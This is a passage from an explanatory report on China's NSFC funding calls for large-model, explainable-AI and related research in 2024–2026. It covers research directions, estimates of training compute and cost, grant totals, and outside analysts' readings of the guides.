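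The last direction covered alignment, the detection of AI-generated content, and fairness. NSFC asked for research on the principles of safety alignment, on aligning models with values and ethics, and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults. Red-teaming had not appeared in January. It cannot prove that a model has no faults, because the testers may not have thought of the right prompt, and this is one reason to study the principles of alignment as well. As in January, NSFC did not define the values it meant.

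Alignment no longer had its own research direction, but more money was available for it. An average grant in the direction that now included alignment would be worth four to six times as much as one of the January grants. However, applicants did not have to cover every topic in a direction, so a grant holder could work only on detecting generated content.

NSFC also tried to bring in new groups. It encouraged companies to apply jointly with universities and barred anyone who had already won an NSFC grant of RMB 2 million or more that year.

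### Large models among the major projects

NSFC's information sciences department also funds major projects, which are much larger and follow a detailed plan for each topic. In both 2023 and 2024 it planned to fund six, at up to RMB 15 million each. None of the eight topics it published for 2023 covers large models or falls under the AI code, F06. They include the tracking of deep-space probes, low-carbon factories and lasers.

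One of the ten topics for 2024 does name large models. It is a deep learning framework for computing systems that mix several types of AI chip. Each type carries out basic operations, such as multiplying matrices, in its own way, so a model prepared for one may not run on another. NSFC wanted a standard library of operations and a common intermediate format, into which developers could translate a model once before moving it to any of the chips. The framework had to support at least five Chinese computing systems, and the team had to test it in at least three fields, such as aerospace, public administration and health.

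This one project could have cost five times as much as the whole January call. It was about running large models on Chinese chips rather than how the models work or whether they are safe. It may not have been funded, since there were only six grants for ten topics.

### Did researchers move towards large models?

Researchers could also study large models with NSFC's ordinary grants, for which they choose their own topics, so the number of grant applications in AI might show whether interest was shifting. *Data and Research Hotspot Analyses* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that NSFC received 2.06 times as many applications in AI in 2024 as in 2018. It spent 1.55 times as much on awards but made only 1.46 times as many, so the success rate fell by almost 30 per cent.

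These figures do not show a move towards large models. They compare 2024 with a year long before ChatGPT, so some of the growth must have come earlier, and NSFC counts fields such as machine vision as AI. Some large-model research also falls outside F06, since NSFC accepted the computer science code F02 in both of the information sciences department's special calls.

The last year of the comparison was also unusual. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2024) report in *2024年度国家自然科学基金项目申请集中接收与受理情况分析* that applications to NSFC's main yearly round, in all subjects, rose by 26.36 per cent in 2024 to 384,564, after a rise of 3.38 per cent the year before. A rule change probably caused much of the jump. In 2024, NSFC stopped requiring researchers to sit out a year after failing twice in a row to win a General Program grant, according to Tang, Yu and Shi (2025) in *2024年度半导体科学与信息器件学科项目受理与资助情况*. AI researchers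 benefited like everyone else, whatever their topic.

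## From theory to building models, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, NSFC called for teams to train a new kind of large language model from scratch, for the first time in its explainable AI programme. A year later, it dropped the programme's small exploratory grants and called for models of 10 and 30 billion parameters, with about half the money. Neither year's guide had a direction devoted to AI safety.

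### The 2025 guide

NSFC published its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* on 24 January 2025, for projects starting in January 2026. It named large models in five of the guide's seventeen directions, the same number as in 2024.

NSFC kept the cultivation direction on the fundamental problems of large models and expanded its coverage of reasoning. Besides scaling laws, emergence and chain of thought, it listed multi-step reasoning and "reasoning extrapolation", which includes length generalization. It also included sample efficiency, or how many examples a model needs to learn something.

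In a separate direction on deep learning theory, NSFC listed four phenomena that occur during training: loss spikes, the edge of stability, grokking, and condensation. The first two had also been in the 2024 guide. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones, then starts getting the new ones right after much more training. In condensation, many neurons in a layer come to respond in nearly the same way, so a big network behaves like a smaller one. Condensation might help explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples can still generalize.

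Three of the larger key support directions took other routes to AI. The one on logic aimed to automate theorem proving. In formal mathematics, people write every step of a proof in a language that a program can check. NSFC wanted databases of such mathematics, better machine translation (presumably to turn ordinary mathematical text into formal statements) and better algorithms for finding proofs. This is close to the programme's original plan of combining rules with learning, because the model proposes a proof and a program checks it against fixed rules. However, the check doesn't make the model explainable, because a mathematician can trust the proof without knowing how the model found it.

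The brain-inspired direction started from the difference between artificial and biological neurons. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, while a biological neuron uses very little energy and does some of the calculation in its branches, called dendrites. Teams had to reproduce at least three kinds of dendritic calculation and improve on existing methods in accuracy, performance and explainability. In the third direction, "humanlike cognitive learning", AI agents would learn about cause and effect by acting in a physical environment.

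NSFC also asked for an explainable large model, which it had not done in 2024. The model would diagnose rare diseases from genetic and clinical data.

### Separating memory from reasoning

The 2025 guide listed three integration projects, the largest type of grant in the programme. One was on structural materials, and another was on an operating system that would develop together with AI models and physical devices. The third was a general-purpose large model "with memory-reasoning separation and hierarchy".

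An ordinary language model stores knowledge and reasoning ability in the same parameters. To add a new fact, developers usually have to retrain the model or put the fact in the prompt. NSFC wanted a model with a separate, multi-level memory that could grow, learn and compress its contents. If this worked, developers could update the memory without changing the reasoning part, which could also be smaller. The design might also help with explainability, since people could check which stored item the model had used, though NSFC did not give this as a reason. But reasoning and knowledge may be hard to separate fully. A model working through a medical case, for example, needs a good deal of medical knowledge just to select what to look up.

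The team also had to build datasets of reasoning in ordinary language and in formal mathematics, and find out why training a model to predict the next token (a unit of text, usually a word or part of one) works so well.

NSFC required the team to test the design by training a model with at least 7 billion parameters on at least 1 trillion tokens. In 2024 it had set the same minimum size for a multimodal model, but teams could extend an existing one. This time the team had to start from scratch, probably because an existing model would already have its knowledge and reasoning mixed together.

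### What the training would cost

A common rule puts the computation needed to train a transformer at about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. For NSFC's minimum, this gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, has a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. If the team used A100s and got 40 per cent of that speed in practice, training would take about 93,000 chip-hours, or 15 days on 256 chips. This is realistic, since Meta reported using about 82,000 A100 hours to train its first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1 trillion tokens in 2023.

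At an assumed price of RMB 10 to 20 per chip-hour, the run would cost RMB 0.9 million to 1.9 million. NSFC offered RMB 8 million to 12 million for the project, so one run would use 8 to 23 per cent of the grant. The team would need more than one run, because it would have to train an ordinary transformer for comparison to show that the new design was better, and some attempts would probably fail. Five full runs would cost RMB 5 million to 9 million, before salaries and data. The team could also have trouble getting chips, because the US export controls cover the A100.

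The grant was therefore enough for researchers to test an idea at a useful size, but far too small for them to compete with the leading companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is nearly 500 times NSFC's minimum, and the largest training runs since then have used more than ten times as many operations as GPT-4. By 2025, 1 trillion tokens was no longer much even for a small model, since Meta had trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion in 2024.

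### The 2026 guide

NSFC took applications under the 2026 guide from 1 to 20 March 2026. It offered seven key support directions and four integration projects, but no cultivation projects.

NSFC had previously funded work on scaling laws through small theoretical grants, but now included them in an integration project on how neural networks change during training. The team would study how scaling laws depend on the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples the network processes before each adjustment) and weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at each step). NSFC wanted the team to find out what causes scaling laws and where they stop holding, and to give developers practical advice on choosing these settings. The team had to confirm its results on models with at least 1 billion parameters. It also had to explain loss spikes, compare at least three training algorithms,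 and design a new architecture that did better than a standard transformer after training on at least 30 billion tokens.

These minimums are much lower than in 2025. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a two-hundredth of the computation for the memory project. On the same assumptions as before, that is about 400 chip-hours and costs less than RMB 10,000. The low cost matters because a team has to train many models with different settings to see what a scaling law depends on.

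The large models in the 2026 guide were for particular uses. For pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, NSFC wanted a model of at least 30 billion parameters, trained on data from 500,000 patients at 100 or more medical centres and then tested at no fewer than 100 institutions. Training it from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would cost RMB 2.4 million to 4.8 million for computing alone, out of a total grant of RMB 3 million to 5 million. A team would almost certainly have to adapt an existing model or find money elsewhere.

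The project on aircraft and space engines is even harder to fit into such a grant. NSFC asked for a model of at least 10 billion parameters that could reason about engineering tasks and use design software. The team then had to build at least three prototype engines with different levels of thrust. Only a group that already worked with an engine manufacturer could realistically apply.

The last integration project was to build a world model that obeys the laws of physics. NSFC wanted a model on the scale of 10 billion parameters that could generate at least 180 seconds of continuous interactive video and would violate key physical constraints, such as the conservation of energy, in no more than 5 per cent of cases. The team would also connect the model to robots or other embodied agents, which had to achieve a success rate of at least 85 per cent on three or more types of task, such as handling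 objects and finding a route.

Some of the key support directions continued earlier work on large models. In one, AI agents would handle all the collecting, cleaning and selecting of training data, including choosing data while a model is training. NSFC had already asked for selection during training in 2024. In another, researchers would build geometric symmetries into at least three types of network. A network with built-in rotational symmetry does not have to learn separately that a rotated object is the same object. This is a form of the programme's earlier approach of combining rules with learning.

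Explainability remained in the programme's title and goals, but by 2026 it had nearly disappeared from the yearly directions. NSFC mentioned it in four of seventeen directions in 2025 and in one of eleven in 2026, which was on scientific imaging.

### Safety without a direction of its own

In 2025, NSFC dropped the programme's cultivation direction on AI safety without giving a reason. It may have thought its November 2024 special call already covered the subject.

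Researchers could still work on some related problems in 2025. The direction on deep learning theory included out-of-distribution detection, or recognizing inputs unlike the training data. A model that can do this could warn users when its answer is likely to be unreliable. NSFC also wanted the work on logic to make AI systems more reliable.

In 2026, the world-model project included uncertainty assessment, "risk-constrained planning" and safe decisions. An agent with a world model can try out a plan in simulation before it acts. It might reject any plan whose predicted chance of a collision is above a set limit. This method depends on accurate predictions, but models have the fewest examples to learn from when accidents are rare. To address this problem, NSFC asked for models that could cope with rare events and recover from them.

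Safety here means avoiding physical accidents. NSFC did not ask in either guide for research on aligning models with values, on harmful output, or on keeping control of AI agents, even though several of the 2026 directions involved agents.

### How much money NSFC offered

| Type of grant | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | about 15, at RMB 0.4 million | none |
| Key support | about 6, at RMB 3 million | about 5, at RMB 2 million |
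| Integration | about 3, at RMB 8–12 million | about 4, at RMB 3–5 million |
| Planned total | RMB 48–60 million | RMB 22–30 million |

The 2025 total was higher than in any earlier year because of the integration projects, which accounted for at least half of it. Total funding for cultivation projects, which best suit theorists with unusual ideas, fell from as much as RMB 20 million in 2024 to RMB 6 million in 2025. In 2026 the overall total fell by about half. Annual funding, averaged over the length of the grants, fell less, from RMB 12.5–15.5 million to RMB 7–10 million.

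NSFC kept cultivation projects in all four of the other Major Research Plans for which NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists grant numbers. The plan on intelligent software offered about 25 cultivation projects and 12 key support projects, for a total of almost RMB 49 million. Its topics include combining logic with learning from data and formally verifying software that does this, so some of the explainable AI programme's original ideas had a place elsewhere in NSFC. The programme's age may be one reason for its cuts, since a plan that has run for several years may have more use for projects that combine earlier results than for new exploratory ones.

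The sums are tiny compared with NSFC's overall spending. The 2025 plan came to about 0.15 per cent of the RMB 37.07 billion that NSFC awarded that year. In 2026 the programme shrank while NSFC grew: in its 2026 budget, NSFC raised its main science fund by 6.09 per cent, to RMB 41.86 billion. (The government's total appropriation to NSFC fell by 14.89 per cent, because of lower spending on major science and technology projects.)

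The budget document does not mention AI. Nor did NSFC's director, Dou Xiankang, in the remarks that Li reported from a plenary session in spring 2026. Dou spoke of pilot grants for ideas on which experts disagree, joint funds with private companies, and support for young research teams. *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that NSFC expected to add about 12,000 projects to its Youth Science Fund in 2026, an increase of more than 50 per cent. NSFC did not direct this money to large models, but the researchers choose their own topics, so the expansion could still pay for far more work on large models than the explainable AI programme does.

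### How CSET and MERICS read the guides

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the 2025 guide. CSET wrote in its introductory note that the Chinese government was funding various approaches to AI, including brain-inspired and cognitive ones as well as large generative models.

That fairly describes what NSFC offered in 2025, though not necessarily what it funded, since it listed nine key support directions for about six grants. NSFC also offered more money for some approaches than others. One grant each for logic, brain-inspired AI and cognitive learning would have totalled RMB 9 million, about as much as the single project on memory and reasoning. By 2026 the description fitted less well. The brain-inspired and cognitive directions were gone, and formal mathematics remained only as one of the tests for AI agents in the data project.

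In March 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, commented on that year's call. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarizes her view that China was increasingly using AI for scientific discovery, in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, through grants that were individually modest but part of a systematic effort.

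The guide largely supports this. Seven of the eleven directions were for a particular field of science, medicine or engineering. For fusion, NSFC wanted generative AI to propose designs for stellarators, reactors that hold hot plasma in place with twisted magnetic fields, using a database of at least 100,000 designs. For biomanufacturing, teams had to design at least three biological components that survive extreme industrial conditions, with no more than 100 laboratory samples to learn from. The grants were modest, at RMB 5 million or less.

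The interest in science, however, predated ChatGPT. In 2022, five of the programme's twelve directions were about scientific and engineering computation. That share fell in 2024, when large models entered the programme, and then rose again. The University of Marburg also links the call to a possible advance towards artificial general intelligence. NSFC does not use that term in the 2026 guide. The closest it comes is the world-model project, which is intended for "general-purpose agents".

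### Other calls in 2025 and 2026

Outside the programme, NSFC offered much more money for physically accurate models. In its 2025 list of major projects, the information sciences department planned to fund six of ten topics at up to RMB 15 million each. One topic was "spatial intelligence", the ability to understand and predict events in three-dimensional space. NSFC argued that multimodal large models trained only on data do not fully understand or follow physical laws.

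It proposed to write those laws in differentiable form, so that a program could calculate how a small change in any quantity affects the result. Developers could then put a physics simulation inside a model and train both together. If the model wrongly predicted where a ball would land, the training procedure could trace the error back through the simulation and adjust the parameters responsible. The team had to predict key physical quantities to within 10 per cent in at least 20 kinds of scene, such as collisions and flowing liquids, and test the system on at least five real tasks. None of the ten topics was about AI safety.

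Several special calls in autumn 2026 also involved AI. On 24 September, the management sciences department announced one on AI-driven quality management, according to 科学网's *基金委管理科学部发布1个专项项目申请指南* (2026). Six days later, NSFC announced eight more, including a joint AI fund with Shenzhen and a call for young researchers on AI in energy science, according to 科学网's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026). None of the nine titles refers to large models or their safety, but the details are in NSFC's online grant system, so the Shenzhen fund in particular could still include such work.

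NSFC's funding for theory may be moving to a new programme. In a notice dated 4 November 2026, NSFC opened applications for a programme on the mathematical foundations of AI (人工智能的数理基础), one of five it runs under the National Key R&D Programme, according to 科学网's *基金委发布5个重点专项2026年度项目申报指南* (2026). Applicants with questions about its research directions call the same number as for the explainable AI programme, which suggests that the same office is responsible for both. The rules are stricter than for an ordinary NSFC grant, because a team normally has to meet every target listed under its direction. Young scientists have separate projects, in which they can try riskier methods. Applications close on 8 December 2026.
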